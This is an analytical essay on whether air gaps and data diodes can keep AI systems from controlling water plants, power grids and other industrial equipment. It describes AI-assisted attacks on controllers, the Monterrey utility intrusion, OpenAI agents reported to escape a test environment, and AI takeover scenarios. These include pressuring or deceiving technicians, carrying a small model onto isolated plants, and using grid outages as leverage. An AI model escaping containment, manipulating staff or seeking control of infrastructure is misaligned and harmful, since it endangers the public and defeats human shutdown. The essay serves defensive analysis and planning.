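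ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* identifies both controllers as WAGO models. It reports that the work took eight hours and 32 minutes and that using the AI cost $535.74. The full cost was probably higher, because Forescout attributes more than $500 to the final stage of development alone and its researchers had to contribute a great deal, including steering the AI out of dead ends and away from false leads.

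An attempt to take the exploit further permanently disabled the controller. Researchers can buy another one, but an attacker who made the same mistake at a plant would lose the device and probably alert the staff, as well as causing an outage, which they might want. Bugs in the Triton malware exposed its makers in a similar way. An attacker can reduce this risk by practising on a spare of the same model, if they know which model the plant uses.

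Forescout concluded that the difficulty, cost and expertise required would make such attacks less attractive than easier ones for now. The Booz Allen tests support this, since models that can get in with a default password don't need an exploit. Finding a new flaw is even harder. In Booz Allen's August tests, only one model understood a real, previously unknown flaw in a large piece of software well enough to exploit it.

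Both findings concern what current models can do with modest effort, and a few hundred dollars is a small sum for a government or a criminal group. The researchers had the controller in front of them, so the experiment shows how an AI might exploit a device it can already reach, but not how it would reach one.

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that this took far less time than it would have without the model. The project aimed to help owners find weaknesses before attackers do. Because the researchers chose what to attack, it is poor evidence of what an agent could do alone.

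It does show how AI could strengthen physical barriers. The team at the example waterworks added its flow switch after imagining one attack. An AI that could quickly try hundreds of attacks on a simulated plant might find others that the team missed.

### What happened in Monterrey

The best-documented case of attackers using AI against industrial systems is the January 2026 intrusion at the Monterrey water utility, where Claude picked out a gateway to the plant's systems but failed to guess its password. The intrusion was part of a larger campaign that hit several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attackers' material, and Dragos analysed more than 350 items from it, mostly AI-written scripts.

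The attackers had Claude plan the intrusion and write and run the tools, and had OpenAI's GPT models process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. Claude's main tool had 17,000 lines of code in 49 modules, and Claude kept revising it based on what worked. A separate program for controlling infected computers went from basic to professional quality in two days. All of it relied on publicly known methods.

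Claude identified the gateway as important within hours of getting into the office network, although nobody had told it to look for industrial systems. Before AI, attackers who knew so little about control systems might have stolen the utility's files and never noticed the server. Owners can no longer assume that ordinary criminals will overlook a plant they don't understand.

According to Dragos, the gateway collected data from the plant and let users control equipment through a web page accessible from the office network. A single password protected the page. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked.

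Dragos's account describes a login page reachable from the office network and a password that the attempts failed to guess. It doesn't mention a data diode, though one would have been an obvious way to protect such a gateway. The case therefore counts as a success for a well-chosen password, not for a diode. That protection is fragile, because the next list of passwords tried may include the right one. In Booz Allen's laboratory, similar attempts succeeded because the devices still had their default passwords.

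Dragos concludes that prevention-only strategies will become less effective as AI improves, and that owners also need to monitor their plants' networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the advice is sound for a barrier like the one in Monterrey, because a faster attacker can try more passwords and routes in the same time. It applies less where no connection exists, because speed doesn't help an attacker there.

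Other attackers who use AI seem to look for the same kind of weakness. CISA has warned that AI-written attack scripts exploit familiar problems such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security*.

### Where each AI started

These cases measured different things, so their results can't be ranked against one another. Their starting points can be compared.

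| Case | Where the AI started | What stood between it and the controllers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's industrial range, to May 2026 | Inside a simulated network | Network steps with no active defence | Best model finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen's model factory, October 2026 | At the edge of the test network, knowing its address ranges | Firewalls, segmentation, security software | All eight objectives met |
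| Forescout's experiment, September 2026 | With the controller and an exploit for another model | Nothing | Ran its code, later destroyed the controller |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2025 | In a simulation, directed by researchers | No real plant | Imitated attacks much faster |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | In an office network that people had broken into | A gateway with one password | No sign of a breach of OT |

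Every AI in the table either started past the point where an air gap would have stopped it or had a network route to its target. Any obstacle it faced let some messages through, and the AI had to produce one that would pass. Today's models are good at this because they can try one approach, read the error and try another, for hours and at low cost.

The table includes only one real plant, and it is the only case where the AI failed at the boundary. One case is very little evidence that real plants are safer than laboratories, especially since the attackers in Monterrey had not set out to reach the plant and may not have tried hard. The January attack might have succeeded at a utility whose gateway still had its factory password.

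Published reports also overrepresent AI's successes and undercount its use in attacks. A company that sells security services has more reason to publicise a robotic arm that an AI moved than a month of failed attempts, and victims often don't know whether an intruder used AI. Investigators could describe the Monterrey intrusion in such detail because they recovered the attackers' own files, which seldom happens.

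### No test of an air gap or a data diode

None of these cases shows an AI crossing an air gap or a data diode, but this is weak evidence that the barriers work, because no AI clearly faced either one.

A small calculation shows how much the number of trials matters. Suppose testers set an agent against *n* similar barriers and it crosses none of them. The true crossing rate could still be as high as *p*, where a rate that high would produce *n* failures in a row only 5% of the time:

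(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If an AI agent fails 100 independent trials in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3%. After ten straight failures, the bound is about 26%. The published record contains almost no trials of AI agents against true air gaps, and with no trials, any success rate from 0 to 100% fits the evidence equally well.

This gap in the evidence matters little for the optical link in a data diode, because the link has no light path inwards. Tests would be more useful for the installation around the link. An agent placed in the office network of a plant with a working gateway might find a forgotten modem, or a maintenance cable that joins the servers on either side of the diode. If it got through, the owner would learn that the diode was not the only connection.

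An air gap is harder to test because it depends on how people behave. One possible experiment would use a model factory like Booz Allen's, with no outside connections, where a contractor brings in a laptop once a week. The agent could email the contractor and the staff, who would have agreed to take part without knowing when the test would start. The testers would count how often anything the agent wrote reached a controller. The closest evidence so far comes from AISI's tests in July, when an agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code and the maintainer refused.

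That same month, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment by finding unknown flaws and broke into another company's live network, an incident that Booz Allen also cites. The test environment relied on software to contain them, and a capable agent can find flaws in software. Having no network cable avoids this weakness because the separation doesn't depend on software.

Records of real attacks don't provide the missing evidence either, because security companies see little of what happens on isolated computers, and a program written by AI looks much like any other once someone has carried it in on a USB drive. An attacker might already have used AI to prepare code for an isolated plant without anyone knowing.

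Attackers also have little reason to try crossing air gaps while so many industrial devices are exposed to the internet. An AI that can easily break into those devices doesn't need to go through a contractor's laptop. If owners take many of them offline, attackers would probably try to cross air gaps more often, and only then would real incidents begin to show how well the gaps keep attackers out.

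## The argument that isolation keeps AI from physical control

An AI can't turn a valve that it has no way of reaching. Control engineers and writers on AI risk have defended different parts of this idea, and together the parts make an argument with five premises:

1. Without robots or willing people, an AI can work equipment only through a command path.
2. Owners can find and remove the command paths that run over networks.
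3. The channels that remain are too slow, or people check them too well, to give an AI lasting control.
4. Enough sites will stay isolated for long enough.
5. An AI denied these sites could not get the same power another way.

If all five premises are true, an AI that wanted physical control of infrastructure could not get it. Some are stronger than others, and how strong they need to be depends on what the isolation is for.

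### Sabotage, continuing control and shutdown

The argument conflates three goals. The first is to prevent sabotage, so that no outsider can break the equipment or make it do harm even once. The second is to prevent continuing control, in which an outsider runs the plant for weeks or months for its own purposes. The third is to preserve people's ability to shut the equipment down, whoever is running it.

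At the example waterworks, a bad PLC program that overdoses the water on a single night is sabotage. Continuing control would require an AI to watch the readings, set the dose as it likes and get around the staff whenever they try to take over. To shut the pump down, the staff may need only a stop button wired into its power supply and someone willing to press it.

| Goal | What an AI needs to defeat it | What an air gap changes |
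|---|---|---|
| Prevent sabotage | One harmful program or command that gets in once | Someone has to carry it in |
| Prevent continuing control | Regular readings and commands, or code on site that can manage without them | Messages travel only as fast as people carry them |
| Preserve shutdown | A way to disable the switch or make people afraid to use it | Outsiders can't reach the switch, but neither can a distant operator |

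*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Stuxnet as a case in which software took over the "intervention" part of a control loop, the part that acts on the physical process, without physical access to the machinery. That description is correct for the code, but the people who wrote it could not steer it once it was inside Natanz, so they achieved sabotage without continuing control. Proof that an AI can't take over an isolated plant therefore doesn't rule out damage to the plant.

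### Premise 1: an AI needs a command path

Software can act physically only through an actuator that obeys it, whether a robot or a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this fact in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how to confine an AI. One option, as summarised by the technology think tank IEET, is to put the AI in a physical container, let it act only through specific actuators and take away things like robotic arms. Isolating a plant applies the same idea to the plant instead of the AI, by putting the plant's actuators out of reach of every AI outside.

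*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) classes Bostrom's proposal as "boxing" and argues that no program can decide, in general, whether a superintelligent AI would cause harm. This is a serious problem for any barrier that has to judge an AI's behaviour before letting a message through, but not for a missing cable, which blocks every message, harmful or not.

IEET raises the separate difficulty that an AI might produce radio waves by moving electrons around inside its own processor and use them to operate nearby devices. A metal enclosure would block the waves, and a plant controller with no receiver would not respond to them anyway.

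The exceptions for robots and willing people matter more. RAND, an American research institute, has warned that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. Suppose the waterworks buys an inspection robot with a wireless connection and an arm. If the robot can open the cabinet and turn the controller's key, the air gap is gone, even though the network diagrams are still correct. The utility can deal with this by treating any robot that can touch the controls as a command path. It can't do the same for a robot that somebody else sends to an unguarded pumping station, although a robot breaking down a steel door would be easy to notice.

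"Willing" is also too narrow. The contractors who probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz didn't know they were doing it. The premise should rule out anyone who does what the AI wants, knowingly or not, which would make it nearly true by the definition of a command path. But the rest of the argument would then be harder to defend, because every person who enters the plant would count as a possible path.

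### Premise 2: owners can find and remove the network paths

Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) defends physical separation, reporting that water utilities routinely use true air gaps and that many industries put them around safety systems. It adds that control systems generally keep running safely when disconnected from the office network. Its author, who had just joined Waterfall Security, a seller of unidirectional gateways, recommends gateways for most plants.

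The article was a reply to Eric Byres, who called protection by air gaps a myth. Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013) identifies Byres as chief technology officer of Tofino Security. Tofino sold industrial firewalls, so both sides had a commercial interest in the debate. In Communications of the ACM, Byres argued that a modern plant needs a steady supply of outside files, such as new control logic from a consultant, a patch or a recipe from the laboratory. Without a network, engineers bring these in on laptops and USB drives, which Byres called "more difficult to manage and just as easy to infect".

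Byres also pointed out that Siemens had stopped recommending air gaps in its security notices and that the major vendors' engineering guides didn't mention them. This is weak evidence that plants can't be isolated, since it shows only what vendors advise. A more useful example is a conversation in Tofino Security's *SCADA Security*, in which an engineer insisted that a plant's turbomachinery was completely isolated. Byres asked how patches got in, and the engineer replied that they didn't apply any. Owners can ask how the last program, spare part and contractor reached the controllers, and if they can't answer for one of these, they haven't found all the paths.

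The two positions are closer than the word "myth" suggests. Byres explained in *SCADA Air Gaps* that the criticism was aimed at the belief that a control system can be truly cut off from the world, and that data diodes are valuable as one layer of defence among several. Byres also accepted that the controls of nuclear reactors may really be air-gapped. Digital Bond concedes that insiders and the process for installing patches remain a risk at a plant with an air gap or a gateway. They still disagree about whether a plant that has to let files in might as well have a firewalled connection too.

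Byres has a good case when it comes to sabotage, because an infected file does the same damage however it arrived. The case is much weaker for ongoing control, because a USB drive doesn't give an intruder the live feedback that helped the AI agents in Booz Allen's laboratory.

Digital Bond puts the choice as one between being 99% protected all the time and 100% protected 99% of the time. Against an automated attacker, neither is as good as it sounds. If each attack has a 1% chance of getting through a firewall and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

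1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A plant that is isolated for 99% of the year still has a cable plugged in for about 88 hours, and an AI can wait for those hours. Isolation is still better than a permanent connection if the owner decides when to connect the plant, watches the link throughout and checks the plant's programs afterwards, because nobody can supervise a connection that closely for all 8,760 hours of the year.

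AI may also help owners find forgotten connections. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, quotes Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, who says attackers can now study a one-off industrial system with "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". Wieczorek, whose company sells security services, adds that defenders can use the same tools to protect equipment with only a dozen units in existence. A utility could use them to look for forgotten modems by comparing its drawings with its phone bills and purchase records, though someone would still have to open the cabinets to check.

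This premise therefore holds for a plant whose owner is willing to search thoroughly for connections and keep searching. It does not describe how most plants are run today, given how many connections assessors and internet scans keep finding.

### Premise 3: the remaining channels can't give lasting control

RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer the best support for this premise in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They hypothesize that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. In their example, an AI tries to intercept a message between two people. As the researchers assume greater powers for the AI, up to inventing new physics, the defenders take their keys offline, add shielding against radio, and finally encrypt the message with a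 truly random key that they use only once.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to force the AI onto routes that take more resources, may fail and may expose it, such as persuading people, though they don't expect a perfect defence. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the same aim of leaving an AI with only highly uncertain attacks. This reasonably describes the effect of an air gap on an outsider, who depends on someone plugging in the right drive.

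*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* responds that several of RAND's safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, people can talk others into opening a shielded room, and an attack may need very little bandwidth. It also cites the "AI box" experiments, in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and often persuaded the person guarding it to let it out. Nobody's safety was at stake in those role-plays, so they are a poor guide to how a plant's staff would behave.

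The point about bandwidth is stronger. Someone who wants to run the waterworks doesn't need to send the pump a command every second, because the PLC already handles the fast decisions. One text message a day with a new setpoint would be enough. Most plants have automated their fast decisions in the same way. Having people carry messages is slow, but that mainly hampers an outsider who has to react to staff fighting back. Otherwise, any protection comes from people checking the messages.

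Continuing control might not even need messages. Stuxnet followed a fixed plan, but an attacker could now try to carry in an AI model that makes its own plans. A small model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), stored at four bits each, takes up:

8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes

A small AI model can take up four gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB drive. Such a model could run on an engineering workstation, read the plant's data and adapt to what the staff did, without contacting anyone outside. No public case of this exists. Small models are much less capable than the ones that have attacked industrial equipment in tests, and an old plant computer might run one very slowly or not at all. Copies at different isolated plants also couldn't coordinate. But an owner can no longer assume that code in an isolated plant can't adapt, so quickly noticing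 a problem and reloading clean programs matters more than it did at Natanz.

### A perfectly isolated plant with persuadable staff

Suppose inspectors have opened every cabinet at the waterworks and found no connections or radios, and nobody brings in removable media. The staff still read email at home. To get a technician to lower the trip point of the flow switch and turn the controller's key to "program", an AI could send a forged notice from the manufacturer or threaten the technician. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that an AI might steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire the people it needs.

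How well the plant resists depends on what people do after they refuse. Assume that each person the AI approaches has a 10% chance of complying. Of the 90% who refuse, half report the request, and a report ends the attempt. If the AI keeps approaching people until it gets either a success or a report, its chance of succeeding first is:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45) ≈ 0.18

If the change requires two people and the AI has to win over each of them separately, the chance falls to 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%. Now suppose that people report only one refusal in ten:

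0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.09) ≈ 0.53

Even with a two-person rule, the AI now succeeds 28% of the time. These rates are invented, and they apply only if the AI never runs out of people to ask. But they suggest that a plant with one keyholder, where staff readily report strange requests, may be safer than a plant with two keyholders where staff don't.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to approve an action, and *Hardening against AI takeover* finds this the most promising part of RAND's work. The safeguard depends on each person deciding independently. Two technicians who trust the same forged manual provide no more protection than one, and a small utility may have only one person on site at night.

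To sabotage an isolated system, an AI needs to deceive only one technician on one night. Keeping control is harder, because the technician would have to keep relaying readings and carrying out instructions through shift changes and holidays, and each request gives colleagues another chance to notice. The main exception is a technician who regards the AI as a trusted adviser, since neither the technician nor anyone else would see anything to report. Even then, any colleague could press the stop button. With a perfect air gap, security depends on managing people rather than networks, and utilities have more years of experience with managing people.

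### Premise 4: enough sites stay isolated for long enough

The sites where an attack would do the most harm are a small share of the total, and their owners have the strongest reasons to isolate them. Even Byres made an exception for reactors. Governments are also asking operators to prepare for months of isolation. However, *Common ICS Cybersecurity Myth #1* grants that a well-maintained air gap is a very effective barrier but says a true one is no longer practical. Digital Bond estimated that connecting plant data to business systems saves a large facility 3% to 8%. A company that forgoes those savings, along with whatever AI automation would add, has to compete with companies that don't.

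Whether "enough" sites stay isolated depends on how many an AI would need. Suppose a country has 100 isolated sites and each has a 2% chance of a hidden connection, which would be an excellent record by the standards of real inspections. If the mistakes at different sites are independent, the chance that at least one site is open is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If each of 100 isolated sites independently has a 2% chance of being open to an AI, an AI that searched them all would have an 87% chance of finding a way into at least one. But the expected number of open sites is only 2, and the chance that ten or more are open is about 0.003%. A 2% chance per site is far too high if opening the gates of a single dam would be a catastrophe, but isolation looks excellent if an AI would need ten power stations at once to black out a region.

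This reassurance depends on each site's isolation failing independently, but plants share suppliers. ISA's *The Air Gap Myth and Reality* warns that attackers who get into an equipment vendor through its supply chain also compromise its industrial customers. Suppose all 100 sites use the same vendor's controller, and there is a 2% chance that it contains a hidden radio. Each site still has a 2% chance of being open, but either all of them are open or none are.

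| Source of each site's 2% risk | Expected number of open sites | Chance that at least one is open | Chance that ten or more are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes at each site | 2 | 87% | 0.003% |
| Half separate mistakes, half a shared vendor | 2 | 64% | 1% |
| A shared vendor only | 2 | 2% | 2% |

With a shared vendor, it is much less likely that at least one site is open, but almost 600 times as likely that ten or more are. The average is the same in each row, so an inspector who looked only at that would miss the difference. A bad software update works in much the same way but needs no hidden connection, because staff install it themselves. It may let an attacker sabotage many sites at once without giving continuing control of any of them.

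Owners can restore some independence by buying from different vendors, which makes training and spare parts more expensive. They can also install each update at a few sites first and wait a month before installing it at the rest. This catches faults that show up quickly, but not code designed to activate later.

Time is the other part of the premise. If each isolated site has a 2% chance per year of gaining an unnoticed connection that stays in place, the chance that a given site has one after ten years is:

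1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

About 18 of the 100 sites would then be open, and it would be normal for ten or more to be open. Yearly inspections that found and removed every new link would keep the number near two. The argument therefore holds only if inspections are funded for as long as the threat lasts. *Hardening against AI takeover* expresses doubt that the world has enough time to prepare. Securing infrastructure could take years, AI might become dangerous sooner, and many of the people who would have to pay for the work don't yet believe in the danger.

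### Premise 5: an AI couldn't get the same power another way

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a RAND study of whether an AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. If all four are necessary, isolating the key physical systems could be enough to block the attempt.

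One of the study's scenarios shows how this might work. The team found that a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. Producing that much would take sustained control of large-scale industrial production, rather than a one-night break-in at a chemical plant, and sustained control is what isolation is best at preventing. But the AI might get around this by posing as a customer and ordering the chemicals, which the plants' own staff would then make.

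Infrastructure is also an unusually good target for an AI without a body, which supports the premise. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) observe that a rogue armed robot soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while a software agent needs neither and can copy itself. They argue that states have strategic reasons to build cyber agents for attacking electricity, fuel and water, so an AI that escaped control might already have been built for the task. They recommend investing in analogue backups to limit the damage. If these services are such an agent's most useful means of exerting power, cutting off its access to them would weaken it considerably.

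The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND asked the wrong question, because taking power requires far less than killing everyone. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million, after which the country surrendered. On this view, an AI could do serious harm at a few connected sites and threaten more harm to make people open the isolated ones themselves.

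The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could occupy it. A government is less likely to surrender to an attacker that can't take possession of anything, especially one that has already used its best option. But a threat can be worth making even if it isn't enough to force a surrender. Criminal groups already extort money from hospitals and pipelines without occupying them.

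Other routes don't involve existing infrastructure. *Hardening against AI takeover* mentions nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and weapons based on undiscovered science. An AI with money could also pay a construction company to build a new plant with whatever network connections the AI wanted. *Option control*, an essay on denying an AI any option that leads to takeover, examines the view that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent one. If so, no combination of network isolation and mechanical safety devices would be enough.

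This premise is the weakest because it covers every other route to power, and nobody can list them all. A more modest version, that the other routes are slower, riskier or easier to notice, is easier to defend. If it holds, isolating plants would make a takeover harder, though not impossible.

### An isolated plant on a connected grid

Suppose the waterworks has a perfect air gap and staff whom nobody can deceive or bribe. Its electricity comes from a regional grid, and an AI has taken over the grid's control centre, which is connected to other networks. If the AI cuts the power, the pumps stop, even though no message has reached the waterworks.

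The utility has a diesel generator that burns 20 litres an hour and a tank that holds 1,440 litres, enough for 72 hours. To get through the three months that Australia asks its operators to plan for, it would need:

20 × 24 × 90 = 43,200 litres

That is 30 full tanks, or a delivery every three days. The fuel company takes orders and plans routes on networked computers, and it has many other customers without electricity. Chlorine arrives by the same kind of lorry.

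The AI can't poison anyone, because it can't change the dose. But it can stop the water by cutting the power, and it may be able to bargain by offering to restore the power if the utility installs a connection. This gives it continuing influence over the people who run the plant, even though the air gap has kept it from gaining continuing control of the plant itself.

Shared dependencies also make site-by-site risk estimates misleading. If all 100 isolated sites draw on the same grid, one control centre that isn't isolated puts them all at risk, and the 2% chance of a hidden connection at each site hardly matters. To protect against this, an owner has to isolate the few parts of the grid that supply the most important sites, or store enough fuel and chemicals to keep those sites running until the grid is repaired.

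AI models also depend on infrastructure, because they run in data centres that need electricity, networks and spare parts. Gruetzemacher lists these among an advanced AI's "survival dependencies". An AI that blacks out a region may switch off some of its own computers. As long as people run the power stations and no AI can, an AI that is trying to keep running has a reason to keep those people alive and working. This is probably the best reason to isolate power stations in particular, because it directly concerns the last of RAND's four requirements, the ability to carry on without people.

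### Keeping the ability to switch things off

An AI's need for electricity protects people only if they can cut the supply. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control are responsible and have spread around the world.

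In all four exercises, players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They had no list of what to unplug first. They also wanted to know how they could stop particular systems without stopping all of them, which pointed to a need for shutdown switches and manual backups. Some thought the switches needed to be physically built into the equipment, in case the AI had already compromised the software. Exercises like these can't show how a real AI would behave, but they do show which plans and equipment experienced officials found missing.

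Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale power generation and distribution keep a rapid shutdown that people operate physically and nobody can bypass by cyber means alone. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity on site. Without this second rule, an AI that survived the shutdown could carry on as soon as the power returned.

Leaders who are able to shut down a country's power may not dare to do it. Gruetzemacher expects a deliberate national power shutdown to cause catastrophic harm of its own, and argues that leaders are more likely to order one if they know that people will still have food and medicine. Isolation helps here in a way that the five premises leave out, because a government can cut outside networks with much less harm if waterworks and hospitals can run for months without them. Preparing for this also seems more promising than relying on a last-minute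 remedy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such remedies (a worldwide internet shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and specialised AI for fighting the rogue one) and considered them unlikely to be reliable against an AI that had already spread.

Isolation also stops a utility's own control room from shutting down a remote site, so staff there must do it. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, concludes that human control has to be designed, exercised and maintained, and should not be inferred from a formal right to override the machine. It recommends giving AI only limited and reversible authority over high-risk equipment. At the waterworks, a stop button unused for five years may have a corroded contact. Even if the button works, operators who have never dosed chlorine by hand will hesitate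 to press it while a town needs water. The utility could test the button and give operators practice by pressing it one quiet morning each month and running the pump manually for a few hours.
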